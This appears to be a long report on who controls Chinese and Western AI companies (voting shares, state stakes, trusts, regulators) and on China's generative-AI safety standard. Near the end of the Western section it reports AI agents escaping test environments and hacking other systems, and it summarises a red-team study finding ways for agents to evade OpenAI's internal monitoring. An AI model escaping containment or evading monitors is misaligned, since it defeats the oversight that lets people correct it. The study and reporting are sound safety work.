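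StepFun moved to a mainland structure for a different reason. Two people with knowledge of the move told Reuters, whose report GDN Online carried, that the company thought this structure more appropriate because it had so much state capital. Its investors include funds of the Shanghai city and district governments, as well as Tencent and the venture firm Qiming. In late April 2026, StepFun became a joint-stock company, the form it needs for a listing. Reports of the change do not include the voting power of its founder, Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice president.

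Moving onshore does not necessarily weaken a founder. It lets investors own shares in the operating company instead of relying on contracts with its legal owner. But China's Company Law lets a joint-stock company create shares with extra votes before it sells any to the public, so Yang and Jiang could in principle have arrangements like Yan's. Moonshot's case shows that officials can make a founder reorganise a company without owning a controlling stake in it. They withheld permission that he needed, and nothing in the reports suggests that they also told him what to build.

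MiniMax still has its Cayman company, perhaps because it listed early. It listed in January 2026, and CnTechPost wrote in May that regulators had become more cautious that year about red-chip companies seeking to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax also depends on two Shanghai companies that Yan controls himself. Under a contract that runs to the end of 2028, they maintain and promote MiniMax's apps and websites and upload content to them. MiniMax can pay them at most US$4 million for 2026, which is small for a company of its size, but Yan would still control the companies that do this work if he lost his extra votes.

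### Alibaba's partnership

Alibaba, the internet company that develops the Qwen models, has no founder with a majority of the shares or votes. Each share carries one vote. According to its annual reports, a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership chooses its own new members and has the exclusive right to nominate a simple majority of the board.

Alibaba's shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else to the seat until the next annual meeting. Removing this right requires 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so the managers need only slightly more than 5% to keep it. Investors who own nearly all of the company therefore cannot easily replace its managers.

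A partner who wanted Alibaba to misuse a model would need other partners to agree, whereas a controlling founder like Liang would need nobody's vote. That may provide some restraint, but the partners are all insiders who have worked together for years, and they answer mainly to each other. The partnership also protects managers from shareholders, much as Yan's ten-vote shares do.

### Ordinary state investment

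The state becomes a shareholder in AI companies in two ways, of which ordinary investment is the more common. A central or local government puts money into a fund, which buys shares on negotiated terms, as a private investor would. State-owned companies also invest their own money. China Mobile, for example, took part in a funding round of more than $2 billion at Moonshot in May 2026.

A state investor of this kind has the votes its shares carry, plus any rights its contract adds, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. It can also end up with less power, as most state investors in DeepSeek did when they accepted partnership shares that gave them no votes. Readers can therefore tell little about a state investor's power from the size of its holding unless the terms are also public, and for most of these companies they are not.

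Zhipu's state investors are easy to identify, but their combined stake is harder to work out. China Daily (2026) reports that several local government funds back the company. Tsinghua Control Technology Transfer, which is linked to the public university where Zhipu began, held 3.53% in January 2026. A stake of that size would matter in a close vote but could not block a decision alone.

It is also unclear whether state investors would vote together. A Shanghai district that invests in StepFun may care most about jobs and tax revenue, while a ministry in Beijing may care more about chips or exports. The Party could tell them all to vote the same way, but that instruction would come from outside the company, and the Party could instead instruct the founder directly without needing their votes.

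### The golden share at ByteDance

The other form is the golden share, a very small stake with special rights. The best-known case involves ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin, and develops the Doubao AI models.

In April 2021 a state-owned company, WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a ByteDance subsidiary. The buyer's owners were an investment vehicle of the CAC and two other state bodies, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. It paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, when the subsidiary was raising its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan. The price was therefore the nominal value of the shares, exactly 1% of the new registered capital, and far less than 1% of what the underlying business was worth.

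The subsidiary mattered because it held the licences needed to run Douyin and the news app Toutiao in China (Bloomberg, *Beijing Tightens Grip on ByteDance With Rare China Board Seat*, 2021). The deal also gave the government a seat on the subsidiary's board, which went to an official named Wu Shugang (South China Morning Post, *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*).

As a shareholder, the state had almost no power, because the other 99% of the votes could pass any resolution, including those that need two thirds. Wu's board seat was more useful, since a director can read what comes before the board and object to it early. Whether he could also stop a decision depends on the subsidiary's articles and any private agreement, which the 2021 reports do not describe. The reports also do not specify what rights he or the fund had over content, and there is no public evidence that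 the state had a veto.

The stake's reach was also limited. ByteDance told Reuters, according to Euronews (2021), that the subsidiary handled only some of its video and information services for the Chinese market. The stake gave the government no share of TikTok. ByteDance Ltd., the group's main fundraising company, is separate from the subsidiary. The deal also came before the Doubao models, and nothing in these reports connects the subsidiary with AI research.

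Alibaba has a similar arrangement. Sayari (2026), a company that sells data on corporate ownership, found that a fund wholly owned by the CAC acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou in January 2023, and says the CAC used the purchase to tighten control over content at the video service Youku and the browser company UCWeb. That is plausible, but the CAC also regulates online content and could have demanded the same changes without owning a share. An outsider could not tell whether Youku removed a programme because of the CAC's regulatory power or its stake.

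These purchases fit a policy aimed at media. Oster and Osawa described the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to oversee all social media and news (*After Beijing Takes ByteDance Board Seat, Tencent and Alibaba May Be Next*). Sayari likewise finds that the government has mostly used golden shares in media and content companies, though it could extend them to other industries. A company whose AI chatbot answers questions about the news is arguably already a content business. But a 1% stake in the company that holds a chatbot's licence would give the state information about the public service, and perhaps not about the laboratory.

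### Votes, money and state holdings compared

The table gives the latest available figures. The April 2025 figures for Zhipu's founders predate two large share sales, and the estimate beside them has the uncertainty described above. ByteDance's figure comes from TikTok chief executive Shou Chew's 2023 testimony to the US Congress.

| Company | Founder votes | Founder economic interest | State holdings |
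|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: about 69.1% (August 2026) | Yan: 22.65% (August 2026) | None among the disclosed large holders (August 2026) |
| Zhipu | Founders and allies: 36.96% (April 2025), perhaps 30% (January 2026) | Tang Jie: 6.1% held directly (January 2026) | Tsinghua Control Technology Transfer: 3.53% (January 2026); local government funds, total unknown |
| Moonshot | Not public (September 2026) | Not public (September 2026) | China Mobile, size unknown (May 2026) |
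| StepFun | Not reported (May 2026) | Not reported (May 2026) | Shanghai city and district funds and Hong Kong's government investment company, sizes unknown (May 2026) |
| ByteDance | No official figure | Zhang Yiming: about 20% (March 2023) | 1% of a Beijing subsidiary (April 2021) |
| Alibaba | No founder majority; partnership nominates most directors | No founder majority | 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary (January 2023) |

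MiniMax's entry could omit a small state investor, because Hong Kong requires disclosure only from those who hold at least 5% of a class of shares. An investor just below that threshold in Class A would have about 1.2% of the votes, too few to make much difference against Yan's 69.1%.

### Whether state shareholders make a difference

StepFun and MiniMax are the most natural pair to compare, because both are in Shanghai, but StepFun has heavy state backing and MiniMax has no large state investor. If state shareholders restrain founders, Jiang should have less freedom at StepFun than Yan has at MiniMax.

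The founders' votes do not show whether state investors weaken founder control, because Jiang's share is unknown and cannot be compared with Yan's. Zhipu also has state investors, and its founders have much less control than MiniMax's, but that is because Zhipu has several founders and no shares with ten votes each. Nothing suggests that its state investors insisted on either. DeepSeek is evidence against such an effect, since Liang kept almost all the votes while taking money from large state companies.

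The boards provide little more evidence of state control. On MiniMax's board, the two directors who are neither executives nor independent both come from private shareholders. Chen Yingjie manages strategic investments at Alibaba, and Liu Wei is president of the games company miHoYo. Zhipu's list of nine directors includes Liu, Zhang and Li from the founders' group, but does not show whether any of the others represents a state fund. The reports on StepFun's restructuring do not name its directors.

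StepFun and Moonshot both moved onshore, while MiniMax did not. StepFun moved partly because of its state investors, but Moonshot's best-known backers are private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Pressure from regulators is enough to explain Moonshot's move, and it may explain much of StepFun's. One important similarity is that all of the companies have published open weights for some of their models.

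Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. State funds may prefer founders who already cooperate with officials, in which case the investment would not have caused the cooperation. Regulators also apply their rules to companies whether or not the state owns any shares.

Alibaba, a private shareholder, may have more influence over MiniMax than any state fund does. It has only about 3.7% of the votes, so MiniMax's founder can easily outvote it, but the company may still need Alibaba's computers to train its next model. MiniMax spent US$75.9 million on Alibaba's cloud services in 2025, equal to 30% of its research and development costs. In August 2026 it proposed raising the 2026 limit on such purchases from US$115 million to US$300 million. Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot and Zhipu, and it competes with all three companies through Qwen.

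The existing evidence is therefore too limited to show that state shareholders change what these companies do. Listing documents such as a public prospectus from StepFun could help. The prospectus would have to identify the company's controlling shareholders, its directors and any special rights that investors keep after the listing, which would allow a proper comparison with MiniMax.

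## How Western founders keep control and what can overrule them

SpaceX and Anthropic have published registration statements, which American law requires from any company that wants to sell shares to the public. StepFun has yet to produce a comparable document. The two American filings show that Western founders can be nearly as hard to remove as Liang Wenfeng. But Western founders face more outsiders who can question, sue or fine their companies, although some of those outsiders see only what a company agrees to show them.

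### Ten-vote shares at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, which owns Facebook and is a large AI developer, in much the same way as Yan Junjie controls MiniMax, through Class B shares with ten votes each. He has about 61% of the votes, according to Meta's 2025 proxy statement to shareholders, but owns only about 13.5% of the company. Meta would have to increase its total number of shares by roughly half, issuing only one-vote shares, before he lost his majority.

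Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then replace the directors. Outside shareholders vote on board seats, mergers and their own proposals, but he can outvote them.

Elon Musk has firmer control of SpaceX, which in early 2026 bought his AI company xAI, the developer of Grok. investingLive (2026), citing the registration statement of 20 May, reported that Musk held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of all votes. Particle News puts his share of the equity at about 42.5%. These figures date from before SpaceX sold shares to the public, so his current share of the votes is probably a little lower.

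SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, says that Musk's Class B shares alone let him elect a majority of the board. He also elects the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the combined votes. In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to the ten-vote shares and pointed out that Class B holders keep their right to choose 51% of the directors until the last Class B share is gone (CII 2026). Musk could therefore sell nearly all his Class B shares and still pick most of the board, provided he kept more than half of the few that remained.

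SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk either. According to the clause quoted in *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive, and he holds that majority. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, called this "not common", since boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive. Meta's directors, unlike SpaceX's, could in principle put someone else in charge in an emergency, until Zuckerberg replaced them.

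### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides control between its founders and a trust. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, a single Class F share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, will hold the share through a company called Founder LLC. It has no claim on profits, and new stock cannot dilute it.

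The founders' share of the equity is far smaller than their share of the votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Those figures imply that the seven founders together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes.

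No founder can use this power alone, because it takes four of the seven to decide how Founder LLC votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them cannot agree, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, which would leave the decision to outside investors. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal, according to a Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

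However, a trust can elect most of Anthropic's board without the founders' votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a Delaware company whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main addition to this corporate form. The trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. They include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

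On paper, Dario Amodei is easier to remove than Zuckerberg, Musk or Liang. The board can dismiss him, and if the directors refuse, the trustees can replace four of them without asking the founders. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to the filing described in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can act only through the directors they choose.

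Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger or a change to the company's charter, so the trust's directors and the founders can block each other on those matters. Liang needs no such second consent. Retraining Claude, or giving someone private access to it, requires no shareholder vote, and the trust's directors could stop such a decision only if management told them in time. Anthropic does have a board committee on safety and risk, and its current members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both owe their seats to the trust.

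Vacancies have weakened the trust's majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 the trust had filled three of its four seats, and three other directors sat on the board, including both Amodeis. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the casting vote in a tie, so he would have won if the two groups had disagreed, even on a question about his own conduct, unless some other rule kept him from voting. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the vacant seat, and the company may change the rule on ties when it goes public.

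It is harder to establish who can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued before the filing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it. Fortune (2026) described a similar "kill switch" held by a supermajority of investors. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees will receive their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders can overrule the main check on them by persuading their employees to join them.

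Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to Reuters reporting in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

### The foundation above OpenAI

A non-profit foundation controls the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *Built to Benefit Everyone*, OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring announcement, explains that the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. The foundation then owned about 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft, so its power to choose directors, which other investors lack, comes from special shares rather than the size of its stake. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, has no block of votes like Zuckerberg's.

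The foundation could have Altman removed, but when the restructuring took effect, its board and the company's had almost the same members, and Altman sat on both. An earlier board used its legal power to dismiss him in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Most of the directors who had voted against him then lost their seats.

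### DeepSeek beside the four

| Company | Votes the leader controls | Who can remove the leader | What outside investors vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 99.72% (August 2026), 99.61% (November 2026) | Only Liang | Nothing, except for the national AI fund |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk: 85.1% (May 2026, before the share sale) | Only Class B holders, so in effect Musk | Ordinary shareholder matters, except the Class B directors |
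| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: about 61% (2025) | The board, which he can replace | Ordinary shareholder matters, always as a minority |
| Anthropic | Seven founders jointly: 50.1% on most matters (once listed) | The board, most of which the trust chooses | The same matters as the founders, who outvote them unless they deadlock |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: no controlling block | The board, which the foundation chooses | Not the election of directors |

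Either 99.72% or 61% of the votes is enough to win an ordinary vote. A more important difference is that Liang's investors agreed to have no votes, while Meta's and SpaceX's can put an objection on record. Anthropic and OpenAI differ more fundamentally from DeepSeek, because each has a body outside management that can change the board.

### Disclosure and shareholder suits

Most of these details are public because the companies had to disclose them, but disclosure has not made founders give up power. Before SpaceX filed, a group of investment officials wrote to complain about the control they expected Musk to keep. Fortune (2026) reported that the filing of 20 May contained every provision they had criticized. The Council of Institutional Investors objected again in June, after SpaceX had amended the filing but kept both the ten-vote shares and the 51% rule. Disclosure had told investors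 about these terms, and enough of them still bought shares for the company to go public.

Shareholders who lose a vote can sometimes sue. A court can order the directors to produce documents and testify under oath, so a suit can reveal decisions that no prospectus mentions. SpaceX's bylaws greatly limit such suits by sending most disputes to arbitration or to the Texas Business Court, which opened in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026). Ann Lipton, a law professor, told TechCrunch that in most cases there would be no lawsuit. She said Delaware had been examining companies with a dominant shareholder more and more closely until a few years ago. SpaceX also bars class actions and requires a shareholder to hold at least $1 million in stock or a 3% stake to make a proposal, according to Particle News.

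Delaware law still requires Anthropic's directors to balance profit with the public benefit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by Claude may have other legal claims but cannot sue over this duty.

Meta's experience suggests that such pressure works slowly. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg's votes ensured their defeat. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, according to the Reuters article in Ya Libnan. That penalty is serious even for Meta and may change what the company does next.

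### Attorneys general, Brussels and Congress

State attorneys general have had more direct influence on OpenAI. They supervise charities, and OpenAI's restructuring involved a charity's assets, so the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose it. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on the condition that the foundation keep its power over the board and that its safety and security committee have authority to halt a model's release. Directors also had to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, on questions of safety and security.

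The committee's power is unusual because it covers the release of a model, which neither the shareholder votes at MiniMax nor the founders' votes at Anthropic do. But people inside the OpenAI group hold that power, and the agreement may change. An expert quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure make it harder to go public at a good price. Attorneys general have no comparable power over Meta or SpaceX, which no charity controls, though they can still sue those companies under consumer protection and other general laws.

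The European Union has broader powers over AI developers, but they are new. Since 2 August 2026, as TNW reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, including Chinese developers.

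The first major test is likely to involve OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. So far neither company has publicly changed its conduct in response, and some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the testing in question. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model once it was on sale but would have much less power over what happened in the laboratory before then.

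The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the AI policy publication Transformer (2026), describes three major proposals, none of which is law as of early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals differ in how early the government could step in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see decisions that never lead to a release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The government can already pressure companies in other ways, as the Pentagon did in its dispute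 with Anthropic, but it has no general power to approve or reject a frontier model.

### METR's test of OpenAI's monitoring

Without such a law, outside evaluators examine American developers largely by invitation. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, carried out one of the more thorough examinations in 2026. OpenAI uses AI agents for its own work and has a monitoring system meant to catch misbehavior, such as an agent copying files it has no reason to touch. METR wanted to know whether an agent could evade that system.

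*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on 22 October 2026, describes the monitoring as it stood on 21 July. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, spent three weeks red-teaming it, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses. They had deep access to OpenAI's systems. An evaluator with only the public version of a model could not have done this work, because the monitoring runs inside the company.

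They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all when their work began. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The model may be running code and using tools during training, so it can do damage long before anyone decides whether to release it.

OpenAI reported in October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This substantial change closes the largest gap the two researchers found. OpenAI might have made the change without their test, but the test at least made the earlier gap public.

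METR could see a great deal, and its interests were separate in that OpenAI's success was not its own, but it could not stop anything. No law requires the access OpenAI gave, so OpenAI could have refused the test and can refuse the next one. The public learned of the gaps three months after the date the report describes, which is quick for an outside audit but slow for systems that change this fast.

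The test also examined a different danger from the one founder control creates, namely that OpenAI might not see what its agents were doing. Even with perfect monitoring of that kind, a chief executive could order the agents to do something harmful, and the monitors would record the agents following instructions. To check the chief executive, an evaluator would need to see who gave the instructions and have someone outside the company to report to.

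### Employees who object or leave

Employees are the people most likely to see such an instruction, because someone has to carry it out. They can refuse, complain internally, tell an outsider or resign. Each option has a downside for them, as a dispute at OpenAI in the same month showed.

On 9 October 2026, thirteen days before METR published its report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

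The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company that gives outsiders deep access has good reason to control what else they receive, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for well-meant reasons. But OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the breach and decided on the penalty, and outsiders cannot examine what it found. Even if its account is accurate, colleagues who are unsure what the rule prohibited may now tell evaluators less. That would make the next outside test less informative, even with the same formal access.

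Employees who resign no longer risk dismissal and can speak about anything their confidentiality agreements don't cover. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down whenever it needed to. Neither departure is known to have stopped a particular project.

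In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to quit. If many did, the companies would lose people they need, but also the people most likely to object to a dangerous order. Those who remained might object less. Employees have the most influence when nearly all of them threaten to leave together, as they did at OpenAI in 2023, but there they used it to protect the chief executive from the board.

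### The press

Journalists depend heavily on such insiders. Two people familiar with Anthropic's plans told The Information that the company was preparing extra votes for its founders, and the resulting article, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, appeared before the filing was public. Reuters then obtained a copy of the filing and published the 50.1% figure in September, about a month before investors could read the filing. This gave critics longer to study the plan, but Anthropic went ahead with the 50.1%. The leak of Liang's remarks in July had a more visible effect, since it apparently helped delay DeepSeek's second funding round.

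## How Chinese rules govern what a model may say

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first assess its safety and file it with the CAC, whereas in the United States it can release one without asking a regulator. The main Chinese rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other government bodies. In its published Q&A on the measures, the government gives several reasons for them, including instructions from Xi Jinping, the spread of false information and the misuse of personal data.

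As of 4 November, China still had no national law specifically on AI, though the state planning agency said work on one would speed up (覃, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). Two days later the legislature adopted laws on corruption, water and Antarctica (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), but none on AI in general. Officials therefore rely on narrower rules.

| Rules | In force since | Main content |
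|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Filing and labels for services that generate text, sound or images |
| Interim Measures | 15 August 2023 | Duties of companies that offer generative AI to the public |
| Labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels, and hidden ones in a file's metadata |
| National security standard, GB/T 45654-2025 | 1 November 2025 | Tests and pass marks |
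| Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | Higher fines, and a general article on AI development and safety |
| Measures on human-like AI companions | 15 July 2026 | Extra duties for services that offer continuing emotional interaction |

The most detailed of these is the national standard, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the same standards committee published in February 2024. The "T" in GB/T marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it exists partly to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get a chatbot onto the market.

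### Choosing the training data

The standard lists 31 risks, from subversion to gender discrimination, and treats material containing any of the first 29 as "illegal and unhealthy information". Before a company training a chatbot for the Chinese public collects data from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company must not collect data from that source. After collecting, it must check another sample and drop the source if that sample exceeds the same limit.

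The company then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models (software that sorts text or images into categories) and human spot checks. In the standard's reference test, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or video, and at least 96% must be clean. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

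Next, workers write and label examples that teach the model how to respond. A reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer, and the person who labels an item may not also review it.

The company does all this work itself, without officials present. Once a chatbot is on the market, however, officials can require the company under the Interim Measures to explain where its data came from, how much it used, how its workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. The company must also provide technical help and data for an inspection.

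"Safety" has a broad meaning in these rules. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a related draft standard on training data, notes that the standard covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

### The company's own tests

When the model is ready, the company tests it with three banks of questions, which it must update at least once a month. The first is for checking the content of answers, the second contains questions the model must refuse, and the third contains questions it must not refuse.

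| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Permitted questions | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |

The company runs the content test twice, once with people judging the answers and once with software, and the model has to reach 90% both times.

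Training a model to refuse more forbidden questions can also make it refuse more permitted ones. With 300 questions of each kind, the Hangzhou company's model must refuse at least 285 forbidden questions and at most 15 permitted ones. Its first version refuses 291 forbidden questions (97%) but fails because it also refuses 27 permitted ones (9%). The engineers retrain it to be less cautious. The second version refuses only 12 permitted questions (4%) but fails because it now refuses just 279 forbidden ones (93%). A model must meet every pass mark to comply, so both versions go back for more training.

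A crude filter will not solve this. If the company blocked every question that mentioned the Communist Party, the model would do better on forbidden questions and much worse on permitted ones. The permitted bank has to include at least 20 questions on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, its history, its image and its heroic martyrs. The model must answer nearly all of these, and it must answer them acceptably, because the content rules still apply. (How real models respond is a separate question, which researchers have measured.)

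The 90% mark is in the main text of the standard, but the 95% and 5% marks appear only in an appendix "for reference". The main text sets no percentage for refusals. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or try to draw out illegal material, and to answer all others.

The company also writes its own test questions, within the limits on number and subject. A company in a hurry has a reason to write easy ones, since they would produce a high score. Officials and outside evaluators can use the same standard to run their own tests, which provides some protection against this. CSET doubts that the stricter requirements are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

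### Political risks and risks to users

The standard places its 31 risks in five groups. The first, violations of "socialist core values", mixes political offences with dangers that most governments try to limit, so the table below splits it.

| Risks | Number | What the rule mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to social stability | 3 | The political order |
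| Terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | 5 | The public, though officials could use some of these politically |
| Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other trait | 9 | Users and other people |
| Commercial wrongs, such as copying protected work or revealing trade secrets | 5 | Businesses and creators |
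| Harm to a person's health, reputation, likeness, privacy or other rights | 7 | Users and other people |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance | 2 | Users |

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political by this count, but politics matters more in the tests than that share suggests, because the risks do not carry equal weight.

For example, the company needs only 20 questions about privacy violations in its bank of 2,000. If it includes only 20, they make up 1% of a typical sample, so a model that got them all wrong would lose about one percentage point and could still pass easily.

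The question bank for the content test must include at least 50 questions on each of the three political risks, or at least 7.5% of the bank in total. A model that failed all of these questions could still score as high as 92.5% and pass. But it would fail the test on forbidden questions, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of them. At least 60 of the 500 questions in that bank must concern the same three risks, so a model that answered all 60 would refuse at most 88%. The bank of forbidden questions must also cover discrimination, but it need not include any questions about privacy or trade secrets.

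The standard also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates every week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the "socialist core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other groups have no minimum.

A single procedure enforces both the political censorship and the user protections in the standard. The same staff run the tests, the results go in the same report and the same regulator receives the filing. A founder who wanted strong protection for users but no political censorship could not adopt only part of the standard. The system also covers more than censorship, since a model could also fail for giving dangerous medical advice or insulting disabled people.

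### Assessment, filing and launch

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". The phrase is vague, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly fits it. Under rules from 2018, the company can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside evaluator, and it sends the report to the cyberspace and police authorities.

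It then applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler process, in which the local office registers it. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the CAC's latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

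In effect, filing works more like a licence than a notice to the government, because officials can order a service offline if its owner skipped the assessment. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Interim Measures borrow for this purpose, do treat filing much like notice of a decision the company has already made, and officials have 30 working days to record a complete application. For the decision to launch a public chatbot, the CAC meets the first two of the five tests for a check, because it learns of the service and can stop it.

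The number of services is growing quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services and 435 registered apps by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. Filings averaged about 50 a month in 2026, up from 37 in 2025, and 133 services completed the process in September and October.

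Foreign companies use the same process. A headline on 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple had completed a filing to bring its AI features to tablets and laptops in China.

These totals are weak evidence of how strict the CAC is. They include only the services that succeeded, so they don't show how many applications officials rejected, how many companies withdrew or how often officials sent models back for changes. A high number could mean that filing is easy, or that companies have learned what officials want and train their models accordingly before they apply.

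### Monitoring, labels and companions

The company's duties continue after launch. If it finds that its chatbot has produced illegal content, it must stop the output, remove it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to officials. If a user is breaking the law with the chatbot, the company must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep records, and report the case to officials.

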